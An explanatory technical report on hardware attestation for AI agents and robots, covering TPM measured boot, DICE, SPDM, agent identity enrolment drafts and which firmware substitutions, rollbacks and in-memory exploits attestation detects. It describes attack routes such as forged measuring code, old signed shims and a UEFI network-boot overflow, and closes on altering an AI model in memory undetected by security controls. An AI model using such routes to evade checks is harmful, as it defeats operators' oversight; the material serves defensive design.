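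A mismatch can occur without tampering. Moving a card to another slot can change the order of the measurements. Dasharo, which publishes open-source firmware, points out that bootloaders add their own measurements, so a verifier may fail to reconstruct some registers even when the firmware is sound.

Missing measurements are harder to notice. If the bootloader starts the kernel without hashing it, the log and the registers still agree because neither records the kernel. Replay can therefore confirm that the log is correct without showing that it is complete. To look for such gaps, Lacko and Švenda ran Linux in a virtual machine with an emulated TPM and used a program between the two to record every command. They tested versions of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux systems, released from 2020 to 2025.

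They found undocumented changes, wide differences between systems, and inconsistent measurement of encrypted system disks. They write that the inconsistent disk measurement made remote attestation effectively useless on the affected setups. The test covers what the software sends to a TPM, so the results should also apply to machines with physical chips. R7's operator should therefore take reference values from the exact software the robot runs, not from the documentation alone.

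### Secure boot refuses, measured boot records

With secure boot, the firmware checks each program's signature against a list of trusted keys and normally refuses to run a program that fails. Measured boot instead lets every program run, including altered code, and leaves a record for someone else to judge.

Secure boot stops an attacker from running a bootloader that nobody trusted has signed. But it accepts an old bootloader from the real maker, with a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the list of forbidden programs covers it. Measured boot records a different hash for the old bootloader, which the verifier can reject. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) notes that measurement can also catch malicious drivers that carry valid signatures. This only works if the verifier has a list of approved hashes that leaves the driver out.

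The record has an effect only if a person or system withholds something from a machine with the wrong measurements. In Wisehart's two examples, the TPM can release the key to an encrypted disk only when chosen registers have the right values, and a certificate authority can refuse a certificate to a machine that did not start as expected. In the warehouse, the stock system withholds the goods.

PCR 7 connects the two methods by recording whether secure boot was on, which keys and lists it used, and which list entry approved each driver or bootloader. Firmware adds each approving entry only once, and a new bootloader approved by the same entry leaves PCR 7 unchanged. PCR 7 is therefore stable across updates but less specific than PCR 4, since it shows whose programs R7 accepted, not which program it ran. If someone turns on the firmware's debugging mode, which could let them interfere with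 startup, the firmware must record that in PCR 7 too.

A robot benefits from both methods. Secure boot can stop unsigned firmware from running while R7 is offline and no verifier can check it. Once R7 is connected, the stock system can check the evidence from measured boot.

### DICE: different firmware, different keys

Many small chips, such as those in motor controllers, have no TPM beside them. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another design from the Trusted Computing Group, suits such chips because it needs little more than a secret and a hash function. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes how a chip combines its unique device secret with firmware measurements to derive a new secret for each stage of the start. In outline:

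next secret = F(current secret, hash of next layer)

F is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from its result to the current secret. The start-up code reads the device secret, hashes the first layer of firmware and computes that layer's secret. It then blocks access to the device secret and passes control to the first layer, which does the same for the second. Each layer can derive a key pair from its secret, and the layer before it can sign a certificate containing the public key and the new layer's measurement.

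The toy function shows how this differs from a TPM register. Suppose R7's device secret is 500 and R8's is 501, and both start layers with measurements 120 and 45.

| Machine and firmware | TPM register after two layers | DICE secret after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| R7, approved | 774 | 720 |
| R8, approved | 774 | 684 |
| R7, second layer changed to 46 | 775 | 721 |

The register starts at zero, a publicly known value, so R7 and R8 get the same result, and the verifier needs a separate fingerprint to tell them apart. DICE starts from a secret that differs in every chip, so its final key depends on both the device and the firmware. A service that has the key for R7's approved firmware can therefore reject both R8 and an altered R7.

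This scheme fails if a layer can read an earlier secret. If R7's altered second layer could read 665, the secret given to the first layer, it could compute 720 and sign as the approved firmware. As before, the toy function is unsafe because anyone who knows 720 and 45 can solve for 665. *Mjolnir* concludes that a root of trust must keep its secrets confidential and must never run or vouch for unauthorised firmware.

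An approved update changes the key too. The service then needs a new certificate for it, which an unchanged earlier layer can sign.

Large chips use the same idea. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's GPUs derive their attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and from firmware measurements. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a variant in AMD's server processors, where the signing key depends on the chip's secrets and on firmware version numbers. Two different programs with the same version number would give the same key, so the scheme also relies on the processor accepting only genuine AMD firmware.

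Agents on phones cannot easily use DICE yet. *Proteus* (2026) tested a logging system on three generations of Android devices from 2017 to 2022. All three had suitable hardware, but no stable public interface gave ordinary apps access to DICE, so *Proteus* simulated it.

### Graphics cards, network cards and motor controllers

R7's graphics card, network card and motor controllers each have their own processor and firmware. Someone could alter a motor controller's firmware to ignore the speed limit, and PCRs 0 to 7 might not change. DroneUp's *Aircraft Hardware Identity*, a design document for drones, lists radio firmware and the flight controller chip among the parts that TPM measurements leave out. It also lists microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the processor works, but this doesn't always hold for PCs because the Trusted Computing Group requires their firmware to measure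 any microcode update it loads.

To include such parts, the main computer has to get a signed report from each of them. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, is a standard way to do this. De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026), in *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, describe the exchange:

1. The main computer and the device agree on a version of the protocol, the features they will use and the cryptographic algorithms.
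2. The computer gets the device's certificates and checks them.
3. The computer sends a nonce. The device signs it, along with a record of the exchange so far, using its private key.
4. The computer asks for measurements. The device returns signed hashes of its firmware and settings, which the computer can compare with reference values.

SPDM works over different kinds of connection, but it doesn't specify how the device makes and protects its key. DICE can provide a way to do both. If a device has one fixed key and its main firmware both computes and signs the hash, altered firmware can sign the approved hash instead of its own. With DICE, code that runs earlier measures the main firmware, and altered firmware gets a different key.

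De Freitas and colleagues built an emulated PC that checks every PCIe and USB device as it starts. A device that fails cannot be used while the firmware is running, but the machine continues starting up. During the firmware stage, the checks increased the number of instructions by 13% on average and processor cycles by 8%. The prototype shows that the checks fit into an ordinary start-up sequence, but emulated devices cannot show how well real ones protect their keys.

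After an SPDM exchange, PC firmware can add the result to the TPM's records. The Trusted Computing Group distinguishes several outcomes, so that a remote verifier can apply its own rules.

| What the device offers | What the firmware records |
|---|---|
| Valid certificates and signed measurements, with an issuer the machine trusts | Success, with the data |
| The same, but the machine doesn't know the issuer | The data, marked as lacking a trusted issuer |
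| Valid certificates and signed measurements, but no answer to a challenge | The data, marked as not tied to the device |
| No certificates, or no signed measurements | A failure, without the data |
| Broken certificates or a false signature | An invalid result, without the data |
| No SPDM | A note of this, sometimes with data from the maker's own method |

The specification only recommends measuring device firmware this way, though a future version may require it. The main firmware must try to detect any separate processor, such as a management controller (a small computer that lets administrators operate a server remotely), and record its presence. If only the main firmware can update that processor's code, the specification only recommends measuring the code.

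Sources disagree about how widely hardware supports SPDM. De Freitas and colleagues write that companies including AMD, Nvidia, HPE and Intel are still designing and producing hardware that supports it. Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate services for such hardware, writes that enterprise servers already support SPDM. Both may be right about different products, so a buyer has to check each part.

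Attestation covers data-centre GPUs well. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an NVIDIA attestation report contains 64 measurement records, and the verifier compares each with a "golden list" of allowed values. For network cards, *TNIC* (2025) presents a research design in which firmware measures the card's controller program and signs the result with a key unique to the device.

A motor controller with DICE could send its signed measurement to R7's main computer over the robot's internal network, and R7 could pass it on to the verifier. If the controller has no signing key, the main computer could try to read the controller's memory and hash it. But the read may go through the firmware being checked, which could return a stored copy of the approved code. For chips it cannot measure, DroneUp uses supply-chain records, including a certificate from the drone's maker that lists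 the installed parts. The certificate shows which chips were in the drone when it left the factory, but it doesn't show which firmware they run now.

### What the start-up hash leaves out

Firmware deliberately does not measure clocks and other values that change by themselves, because they would give every start a different result. It also leaves out passwords, which could otherwise appear unencrypted in the log. A manufacturer may let the owner choose whether to measure certain settings, but the firmware must then record the choice in PCR 1. An owner may also be able to turn measurement off entirely. The firmware then has to disable the TPM, so R7 would have no valid quote to send and would fail the check.

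Machines that can detect when someone opens the case are not required to record it, which also helps a dishonest operator. A contractor could open R7 and attach instruments without leaving an entry in the log.

The specification's detailed rules also stop at the bootloader. Whether the registers cover the kernel, the agent's program or its AI model depends on the operating system and how its owner has configured it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files as programs open or run them, and it protects its log with PCR 10. If R7's operator hasn't turned on IMA, someone could replace the agent's program without changing any of the firmware's registers.

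Even a complete set of start-up measurements does not record later changes in memory. Suppose R7 starts with its register at 366, and an attacker then exploits a flaw in its network software to write new instructions into memory. The boot stages do not run again, so nothing extends the register, and R7's TPM keeps signing 366.

The Trusted Computing Group warns that the operating system may update an add-in card's firmware while the machine is running, an ordinary change that leaves PCRs 2 and 3 out of date until the next start. Waking from sleep doesn't refresh the record, because the TPM restores its saved registers. A robot that sleeps every night but goes months without restarting therefore keeps its original measurements for that whole time.

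Wisehart leaves attacks that happen after startup to other security tools, but argues that these attacks will not survive a restart if everything is set up correctly. A restart clears instructions that exist only in memory. However, if the attacker has also changed a file that nobody measures, that file can bring the attack back. A nightly restart would keep R7's measurements less than about a day old, but an attacker could still control the robot between restarts.

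IMA extends the record to programs that start later, but it hashes their files, so it does not detect changes to a program already in memory. Some processors can also start a new chain of measurements in PCR 17 without a restart. This gives the verifier a more recent record of the code the processor launched, but an attacker can still alter that code in memory while it runs.

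## Enrolling an agent so that its name is tied to chip and firmware

R7's fingerprint identifies its chip, and its registers record its firmware, but neither contains its agent's name, so enrolment makes the connection. In Drake's proposed registry, the registrar checks the chip and records which name belongs to it. This covers only the chip, so a service that also needs to check the firmware must ask R7 for a quote of its registers. The registry's record and the quote can be joined in several ways, which differ most in what happens to R7's name when its firmware changes.

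### The registry draft and its versions

Drake revised the registry draft repeatedly during 2026. The mid-April version was intended for the Standards Track, the route to an Internet standard. On 29 April Drake changed the intended status to Experimental, a category for designs that people want to try out. A version dated 23 May expired on 24 November. The version dated 27 October is also Experimental and expires on 30 April 2027. It is still an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and has no formal standing as a standard.

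The May version uses a well-known pair of TPM commands, MakeCredential and ActivateCredential. The October version replaces them with a stricter exchange. R7 explains the older method first because it is easier to follow.

### R7 enrols its chip

The exchange needs two keys because the endorsement key (EK) can only decrypt. It cannot sign R7's requests. R7's TPM therefore creates an attestation key (AK), which can sign. The manufacturer has certified the EK but knows nothing about the AK, so the registrar has to find out whether both keys are in the same chip. In the May version, Drake sets out these steps:

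1. R7 reads the EK certificate from the TPM's permanent memory and has the TPM create an AK.
2. R7 sends the registrar the certificate, the AK's public key and the TPM's description of the AK, which lists its properties.
3. The registrar checks the chain of signatures from the EK certificate up to the manufacturer's root. It also works out whether the TPM is physical or virtual.
4. The registrar computes the fingerprint from the public EK and asks the registry whether another identity already uses it.
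5. The registrar picks a random secret and encrypts it with MakeCredential, so that only the TPM holding this EK and this AK can recover it.
6. R7 passes the encrypted secret to its TPM, which recovers it with ActivateCredential. R7 sends the secret back.
7. If the secret is right, the registrar registers the new identity and issues a certificate that ties the AK's public key to the agent's name.

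The TPM derives the AK from the same internal seed as the EK, so R7 can recreate the AK when needed without using the TPM's scarce permanent memory.

Checking the fingerprint before the challenge has a small drawback, because someone who has only copied R7's certificate might learn from the registrar's answer whether R7 is enrolled. In the October version, the fingerprint check comes last. The registry also repeats the check when it writes the record, so two registrars cannot enrol the same chip at the same moment.

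The name contains no information about the chip. In the October version, the registry draws 20 random consonants and writes them in groups, as in "id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg", an example that Drake reserves for documentation. There are 19²⁰ such strings, about 3.76 × 10²⁵. By contrast, Nguyen and Husain compute an agent's identifier from its public key, so changing the key changes the name. Drake's registry links the name to the chip only in its records, so an owner can replace the chip and keep the name.

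### Why the challenge shows that both keys share a chip

A signature from the AK would not be enough. A program on a laptop can make a key, claim that the key is inside R7's TPM and produce perfectly valid signatures with it. The registrar needs an answer that depends on both keys, and MakeCredential provides one. In outline:

name(AK) = H(description of the AK)

k = F(seed, name(AK))

challenge = Encrypt_EK(seed), Encrypt_k(secret)

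H is a hash function and F is a one-way function. The seed here is a fresh random number that the registrar chooses, unrelated to the seed inside the TPM. MakeCredential uses only public keys and random numbers, so the registrar can run it in ordinary software.

R7's TPM decrypts the seed with the private EK. It then computes the name of the AK that R7 has loaded itself, and derives k from the seed and that name. If the loaded key is not the one the registrar named, the TPM gets a different k and returns an error.

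| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| A thief sends R7's copied certificate with a key made on a laptop | The laptop cannot decrypt the seed |
| The thief uses another TPM with R7's certificate | That TPM has a different EK and cannot decrypt the seed either |
| The thief asks the registrar to enrol the laptop's key, and malware passes the challenge to R7's TPM | R7's TPM can decrypt the seed, but the key it holds has a different name |
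| Malware on R7 enrols an AK that is inside R7's TPM | The enrolment succeeds |

In the third case, the thief might first try to load the laptop's key into R7's TPM. The TPM accepts keys from outside unless they have the property "fixedTPM", which marks a key as unable to leave the chip that made it. This property is part of the AK's description and so affects the AK's name. The registrar therefore has to check that the description includes it. The May steps have R7 submit the description but do not mention this check.

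In the fourth case, the proof about the chip is genuine, even though the owner did not ask for it. The thief still needs access to R7 for every signature, because the AK stays there. But the malware has used up the only identity the registry allows for that chip.

### The October exchange

In the October version, Drake requires what the draft calls an authenticated creation. The registrar no longer asks R7 to return a secret. It sets up a secret that stays inside the TPM and has the TPM use it to vouch for each new key:

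1. The registrar encrypts a random value with the public EK and sends it with a nonce. R7's TPM decrypts the value, keeps it inside and answers with a nonce of its own. The registrar and the TPM can now compute the same session key.
2. The registrar sends a command to derive the EK again from the TPM's seed. The TPM returns the public key with an HMAC, a keyed hash that only a holder of the session key can compute. The registrar continues only if this public key matches the one in the manufacturer's certificate.
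3. The registrar sends a second command, to create the AK from a fixed template. The TPM returns the new public key, again with an HMAC.

The HMACs cover each key's properties and a fresh challenge from the registrar. They show that the certified chip created the AK as the registrar specified and in response to this request. R7 cannot choose the AK's properties, and only the large number that makes each key unique differs between TPMs.

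The session gives the registrar some power over R7, because the registrar could use the session to authorise other commands in the same part of the TPM. Drake therefore requires the agent to inspect each command and pass on only the two it expects.

The May version has a certificate for the AK. In these steps, the registry's record instead lists the AK's public key beside the fingerprint, and the registrar vouches for the connection in short-lived tokens. A service that accepts such a token normally doesn't repeat the registrar's checks, so it relies on the registrar having done them properly.

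In October, Drake's own registrar still enrolled TPMs with an earlier proof. It used credential activation when an agent added a TPM to an existing identity.

### What the attestation key signs

After enrolment, R7 can use the AK to answer the registrar's challenges and get tokens, and can also use it for other messages. In *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (2026), Drake proposes that AI agents add hardware evidence to their emails so the receiving server can check that the sender has access to a genuine TPM or similar component. The version of 29 April 2026 is an individual draft, intended for Experimental status, that expired on 31 October. The October registry draft cites a newer version, also from October.

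The evidence shows only that the sender had access to the hardware. The message could have been written on another machine and sent to R7 for signing. Drake also points out that a genuine chip does not by itself show that its key belongs to the agent named in the email. The receiving server has to check that in the registry.

Using one key for several purposes creates a risk that a signature made for one will be accepted for another. If an email and a login challenge had the same format, an attacker could get R7 to sign a login challenge as if it were an email, then use the signature to log in. Drake therefore requires the signed data to include a marker of its purpose, such as a fixed label.

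So far the evidence of real use comes from Drake's own services: a registrar in beta and two services in alpha that accept its identities, one for agents' email and one for chat. In May the registrar had just over 20 test identities, and the email service had 309 accounts. The October draft gives no totals and lists no implementation by anyone else.

### A name without a firmware check

None of the enrolment steps in either version reads a PCR. Suppose someone altered R7's bootloader before enrolment, so that the register in the earlier example holds 397 instead of the approved 366. The EK, its certificate and the AK are unchanged, so the exchange succeeds. R7 gets a valid, hardware-backed name while running altered code.

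Drake intended this. The May version leaves malware on the host to measured boot, remote attestation and similar defences, and advises operators to add them wherever malware is a realistic threat. Drake presents the refusal to claim "host integrity" as a strength of the design. The October version also states directly that "measured boot, endpoint posture, behavioral policy, and authorization are separate layers".

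A good reason to keep a robot's name separate from its firmware is that the name has to last through many software updates. As Drake puts it, "the 'brain' changes, the identity does not". If the name depended on the firmware, every update would put the robot's permissions and history at risk.

The May version describes a warehouse checking a new robot's registered name against the manufacturer's delivery list. Drake presents this as a practical defence against supply-chain attacks, including counterfeit hardware, swapped robots and malicious firmware installed during shipping. The check can catch a swapped robot, because the replacement has a different TPM, but not malicious firmware on the right robot, because the TPM and the name are unchanged. Drake recommends regular attestation with PCR values to detect software changes after delivery, and the warehouse should also ask for this evidence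 when the robot arrives.

### Adding the firmware with a quote

A quote, which R7's TPM signs with the AK, supplies the missing evidence:

quote = Sign_AK(PCR digest, nonce, optional application data)

The verifier sends a nonce and a list of registers to read. The TPM reads those registers, hashes their values together into the PCR digest and signs the result. The TPM has only one small field for outside data, so a program that sends more than a nonce, such as the agent's name and a description of its request, usually hashes the nonce and the other data together and puts the hash in that field.

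Altered firmware on R7 might submit a false statement containing the approved register values for the AK to sign. The TPM won't sign it because the AK is a "restricted" key. The TPM uses a restricted key to sign only statements it has produced itself, or outside data that it has hashed itself and checked to make sure it does not imitate one of those statements. With an ordinary signing key, the TPM would sign a made-up quote like any other message.

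The verifier therefore depends on enrolment even for the firmware claim. If the registrar had accepted an AK without checking its properties, the owner of that key could sign any register values at all. Once the registrar has checked them, the verifier can take these steps:

1. Look up the AK that belongs to R7's name and check the quote's signature with it. This confirms the chip.
2. Check the nonce, and any application data, against what the verifier expects.
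3. Compare the PCR digest with reference values, or use the event log to work out which components started.

It is safer to take the reference values from the manufacturer's published values, or from a machine that the operator has installed from trusted copies. Taking a quote when R7 enrols and approving its values is simpler, but if R7 was already compromised, the verifier would record 397 as correct and later reject the real firmware, which gives 366.

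The quote also doesn't show which program on R7 requested it. One TPM normally supports one identity in Drake's registry, so any program on R7 that can use the AK can act under that identity. If a technician runs a different agent on R7 with permission to use the TPM, that agent could sign as the usual one.

### Three ways to join fingerprint and firmware hash

An operator can combine the device fingerprint and the firmware hash into one identifier, report them as separate claims under one signature, or configure the TPM to release a key only if its registers match the expected values.

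| Method | An attacker replaces the firmware | The operator installs an approved update |
|---|---|---|
| Combined identifier | R7 appears under a new, unknown name | R7 also gets a new name and has to enrol again |
| Separate claims | R7 keeps its name, but the firmware claim fails | R7 keeps its name and passes once the verifier has the new reference values |
| Sealed key | R7 cannot sign under its name | R7 cannot sign until the operator has prepared the key for the new values |

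A **combined identifier** sets the agent's name to H(fingerprint || firmware hash). Suppose R7's fingerprint is 208 and its approved firmware value is 366. The toy function from the firmware example, H(x, y) = (31x + y) mod 997, then gives the name 832. The altered bootloader changes the firmware value to 397 and the name to 863. An approved firmware update that changes the first measurement from 120 to 121 gives a firmware value of 330 and the name 796.

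The stock system recognises only 832. It can refuse the other two numbers, but it cannot determine from them whether the cause is an attack, an update or a different robot. After an approved update, somebody has to move R7's permissions and records from 832 to 796.

A combined identifier also weakens the limit on identities per machine. In the earlier example, four versions each of the firmware, bootloader and kernel gave 64 possible register values. R7 could appear under 64 names without new hardware, and more if its operator could enrol altered versions. An operator with a bad record could get a new name by changing one component. Services could prevent this by checking the fingerprint separately, but they would then be relying on the fingerprint instead of the combined name.

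Anyone who knows 208 and 366 can compute the name 832, so R7 still needs a key to show that the name belongs to it. A DICE key avoids this weakness but, like the name, changes with every update to the measured code.

A quote puts separate claims about identity and firmware under one signature. The AK's signature can be traced through the enrolment record to R7's chip and name, and the PCR digest describes its firmware. If an attacker replaces the firmware, the stock system can still identify R7 and detect that the firmware check failed. It could then let R7 return to its charging station but refuse to release goods. The failed check stays in the records under R7's name even if the attacker later restores the old firmware.

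An approved update does not change the name. The operator has to give the verifier the new reference values before the robots restart, or healthy robots will fail verification.

A careless service can check the name and ignore the firmware. In the May version, Drake suggests that hospitals and other regulated sites require both a hardware-backed identity and software evidence that matches a known PCR baseline. The October version lets an operator attach such evidence to an agent's name but does not require it.

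A common format would make both kinds of claim easier to handle. *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation* (Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for claims about a cryptographic module and the keys inside it. It is an IETF working group draft, which gives it more standing than an individual draft, and it is intended for the Standards Track. The October 2025 version expired on 11 April 2026.

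With a sealed key, the TPM checks the registers itself, so the stock system needs no reference values, and a valid signature implies that R7 started correctly. The stock system must still verify that the key is sealed, because otherwise the operator could enrol an unsealed key and sign with any firmware.

If an attacker replaces the firmware, R7 cannot sign. This may look the same in the stock system as a flat battery or a broken network connection. An approved update also stops R7 from signing unless the operator has already sealed the key to the expected new values or used a condition that accepts any values approved by a trusted signer.

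The strength of the binding also depends on what the TPM releases. It can keep the private key inside and block its use when the registers are wrong. Or it can release a secret into ordinary memory, where malware can copy it after a correct start and use it on another machine. *vex-hardware*, a software library for AI agents, takes the second approach. The agent's name is its public key, and an optional field holds a TPM-sealed seed from which a program can restore the private key. While the agent runs, its private key is in the program's memory. The code that defines the identity sets no PCR condition, and by default a new agent has no sealed seed.

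In Drake's October version, the enrolled key (the AK) cannot be sealed, because a TPM stores PCR conditions in a key's authorisation policy and the AK's fixed template requires that policy to be empty. R7 could seal a different key, such as the one that unlocks its disk, and use the AK for quotes.

Separate claims for chip and firmware are the best basis for a robot that has to keep its name for years. They let services distinguish an unknown machine from a known machine with the wrong firmware. A sealed disk key is a useful addition because it can stop altered firmware from reading the agent's files even when R7 is offline.

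### DIDAuth-IoTFW: a firmware hash in a credential

*DIDAuth-IoTFW* (Wijesundara, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes another design with separate claims, this one for smart-home devices. For each firmware release, the manufacturer issues a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement in a standard format. The credential contains the version, the device model, the SHA-256 hash of the firmware and the address of a blockchain program that records which credentials the manufacturer has withdrawn.

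Before it sends an update to a device, the home's gateway checks the credential. The device is meant to repeat the checks and install the firmware only if all of them succeed:

- The manufacturer's signature is valid.
- The hash of the received firmware equals the hash in the credential.
- The manufacturer has not revoked the credential.
- The credential names the expected blockchain program.

Each device has its own identifier and private key. The manufacturer vouches for the firmware's hash in a signed credential. To report which firmware it has installed, the device can wrap this credential in a second message, called a presentation, and sign it. An approved update brings a new credential but leaves the device's identifier unchanged. If an attacker alters an update in transit, its hash won't match the one in the credential, and the device should keep its old firmware and identifier.

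The researchers argue formally that an attacker can get a device to accept different firmware only by forging the manufacturer's signature or finding two files with the same hash. They assume that the manufacturer is honest and that the device performs the checks.

The prototype used ESP32 microcontrollers as the devices and two Raspberry Pi 5 computers as the manufacturer's server and the gateway. In tests, the system reportedly blocked every attack that used forged credentials, revoked credentials or a compromised gateway. It also correctly distinguished valid from revoked credentials in all of a further 200 trials, half with each type.

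The revocation results are clear, but the other two tests show less than the summary suggests. The published log covers five rounds of each attack. In every forgery round, the verifier stopped because it could not find the attacker's identifier, "did:local:attacker". This shows that the system rejects an unknown manufacturer, but doesn't test whether it detects edits to a known manufacturer's credential, although the researchers write that signature checks caught such changes. In the gateway rounds, the error message consists of a failed lookup and the word "proof", which suggests that the credential lacked its signature field. The researchers also sent those credentials straight to a server, so the log does not show an ESP32 rejecting firmware from a hostile gateway.

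Verification took less than 1.2 seconds. The figures for registering an identifier and revoking a credential conflict. In one passage, these operations sometimes took 1.75 seconds or more, while in another, registration took less than 1.2 seconds and revocation at most 1.1 seconds in every test. Either speed would be acceptable for firmware updates, which are rare. The ESP32 had enough memory, with 60 to 70 kilobytes free throughout 100 cycles.

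Without an internet connection, the gateway can check signatures but cannot find out about revocations. The ESP32 boards keep their private keys in encrypted flash memory, which the researchers acknowledge is less secure than a dedicated chip. They suggest adding one to commercial products.

The biggest difference from a quote is when the device computes the hash. In DIDAuth-IoTFW, the device hashes an update before installing it but does not measure the firmware at each start. An attacker who writes altered firmware directly to the memory chip therefore avoids the check. If that firmware can still use the device's key, it can sign a presentation containing the old, valid credential. R7's quote would reveal the change because R7's start-up code measures the firmware before it runs.

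## Which firmware substitutions and rollbacks are caught

The verifier can detect replaced firmware on R7 from a quote only if it compares the register values with current reference values and the code that took the measurements is intact. Some attacks don't change the register values, so this comparison misses them.

### Four cases on one robot

After an approved start, the toy register from the firmware example holds 366. Suppose four attackers each tamper with R7's main firmware and leave the bootloader and kernel alone. The firmware's measurement, normally 120, becomes 150 in the first case, 210 in the second and 119 in the third, and stays at 120 in the fourth.

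| What runs on R7 | Signature check at startup | Register | Comparison with current reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned malicious firmware | Fails, if the processor makes one | 283 | Fails |
| Signed firmware for another product | Passes, if both products use one signing key | 117 | Fails |
| An older signed version with a known flaw | Passes, unless the machine blocks old versions | 402 | Fails |
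| Approved firmware, exploited while running | Passes | 366 | Passes |

In all four cases the quote has a valid signature and the right nonce, so only its register values can reveal the change.

The first attacker writes malicious firmware to the flash chip from which R7 starts. R7 keeps running the old firmware and correctly reporting 366 until it restarts. Secure boot relies on the main firmware to check later programs, so it may not stop this attacker, who has replaced that firmware. Some processors can check the main firmware before it runs. AMD's version of this feature, Platform Secure Boot, permanently ties a processor to one manufacturer's signing key, but Shen and Qin (2026) write in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that most motherboard makers leave it unconfigured. On such a board, R7 would start the malicious firmware, and the value 283 might be the first sign of it.

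The second attacker installs firmware for another of the manufacturer's products, such as a conveyor belt. This firmware is genuine but may lack R7's speed limit or misread its sensors. The verifier rejects 117 if it has a separate list of values for each model, but not if it accepts everything the manufacturer has ever released. It also has to get R7's model from a source the attacker can't change, such as the operator's inventory. The firmware credentials in DIDAuth-IoTFW name the device model, which a verifier needs to build such a list.

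The third attacker carries out a rollback, reinstalling last year's version and then using its known flaw to take control of R7. This is harder to catch than the first two substitutions because 402 used to be a correct value, so the verifier will reject it only if somebody has removed it from the list.

DICE keys and sealed keys don't remove the need for this housekeeping. With DICE, rolling back the firmware restores its old key, and therefore its old access, unless the service has stopped accepting that key. With a sealed key, an attacker who kept a copy of the file sealed to the old register values can restore it along with the old firmware.

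The fourth attacker changes nothing that R7 measures, so even a perfect list of reference values makes no difference.

### Old bootloaders with valid signatures

A rollback problem with shims came to light in June 2026. Shims are small bootloaders that Microsoft signs so that Linux systems can start on machines with secure boot. The security company ESET found 11 shims that were known to be defective but still had valid signatures, including at least one from 2013. According to Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026), this made secure boot trivial to bypass for 13 of the 14 years it had existed.

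An attacker can bring one of these old shims to a machine and use it to run code before the operating system starts, even if the machine has never used one, according to CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026). Most of the affected shims are version 0.9 or earlier. Microsoft's remedy is to add them to each machine's list of forbidden programs, but a machine still trusts them until it applies the update.

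A verifier can react faster because it has a single list to update and doesn't have to wait for every robot. It can reject an old shim's hash, which R7's firmware records in PCR 4, as soon as its operator learns of the flaw. It can also check PCR 7 to see whether R7 has applied Microsoft's update, because that register covers the list of forbidden programs. PCR 7 doesn't identify the shim that ran, so checking it alone is not enough.

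### When the attacker controls the measuring code

All of these comparisons assume that the first measurement was accurate. If R7's root of trust is in the same flash chip as the rest of the firmware, and the processor doesn't check it, an attacker can replace the measuring code with a version that always sends 120 to the TPM, whatever firmware it is about to start. The register ends at 366. The event log lists 120, 45 and 300, and replaying it also gives 366. Every check passes even though R7 is running malicious firmware, because the signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh, the log is consistent and the values are approved.

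Shen and Qin point out that an attacker can write to the flash chip through a server's management controller, without opening the server. These controllers work even when the server is off, and their own firmware has serious flaws. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers report 18 vulnerabilities in the controller firmware they examined, and nine working exploits.

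A robot such as R7 may not have a management controller, but its agent may depend on a model that runs on a rented server with one. Cloud companies often rent a whole GPU server to one customer and later to another. Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware security products, warns that malicious code left by one customer could affect the next. It cites a flaw in widely used controller firmware that let attackers bypass the login remotely and had the maximum severity score of 10. Asking for a quote before loading anything onto the server is a useful precaution for a new customer, but the quote may not cover the controller, because the Trusted Computing Group doesn't always require the main firmware to measure it.

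### An 18-year-old flaw in approved firmware

The fourth case, in which somebody exploits approved firmware, became more concrete on 22 October 2026, when the TianoCore project published an advisory about a flaw in EDK II. Most hardware makers build their PC and server firmware from this open-source code. TianoCore rated the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, at 9.5 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that in late November the two companies described how their AI models had each found it. The companies trace the mistake to April 2008.

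The mistake is in the code for network boot, which lets a machine load its operating system from a server instead of its own disk. Companies use it to set up many machines at once. An attacker who can reach a machine over the network while it boots this way can make the firmware write past the end of a memory buffer without a password. This will at least crash the machine and stop it from starting. To run code on the machine, the attacker also has to know which firmware build it uses.

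Google's team found the flaw in May with a review system based on its Gemini models, then tested what an attacker could do with it. Their code altered the firmware's signature checks in memory, and the machine then started an unsigned operating system with secure boot still on. Anthropic reports that an unreleased model found the same flaw in early September by reading the code. The model also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before passing it on. The flaw may have survived partly because the network code package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

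Measurements would reveal some uses of this flaw but not others. According to the security company Quarkslab, the firmware in an ordinary network boot downloads a boot program, verifies it if secure boot is on, and runs it. By that point, the root of trust has already measured the main firmware. The attacker hasn't altered the copy in the flash chip, so PCR 0 has its approved value. PCR 7 still records that secure boot is on.

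If the attack disables only the signature checks, the firmware still extends PCR 4 with the unsigned program's hash before starting it, and the verifier finds an unknown hash. But the attacker's code runs inside the firmware that takes this measurement, so it could also make the firmware send the TPM the approved program's hash instead. In the toy example, PCR 4 holds 120 when the attack begins. An attacker who extends it with 45 and then 300 gets 366, while R7 runs a different bootloader and kernel. The TPM cannot detect this because it accepts measurements from whatever code is in control.

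Once R7's manufacturer releases corrected firmware, which will have a different measurement, the operator can remove the flawed version from the reference values so that the verifier catches any return to it as a rollback. EDK II already contains the fix, but manufacturers are still adding it to their own firmware one model at a time. Until R7 receives it, the flawed version is also the newest approved one, so the verifier can't require a newer version. In the meantime, the operator can reduce the risk by turning off network boot.

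### Altering a model in memory

An attacker may leave the firmware unchanged and attack the AI model directly. Eclypsium published a demonstration of this, made in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, on 29 October 2026. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the compromise could affect a model's reasoning while going undetected by traditional security controls.

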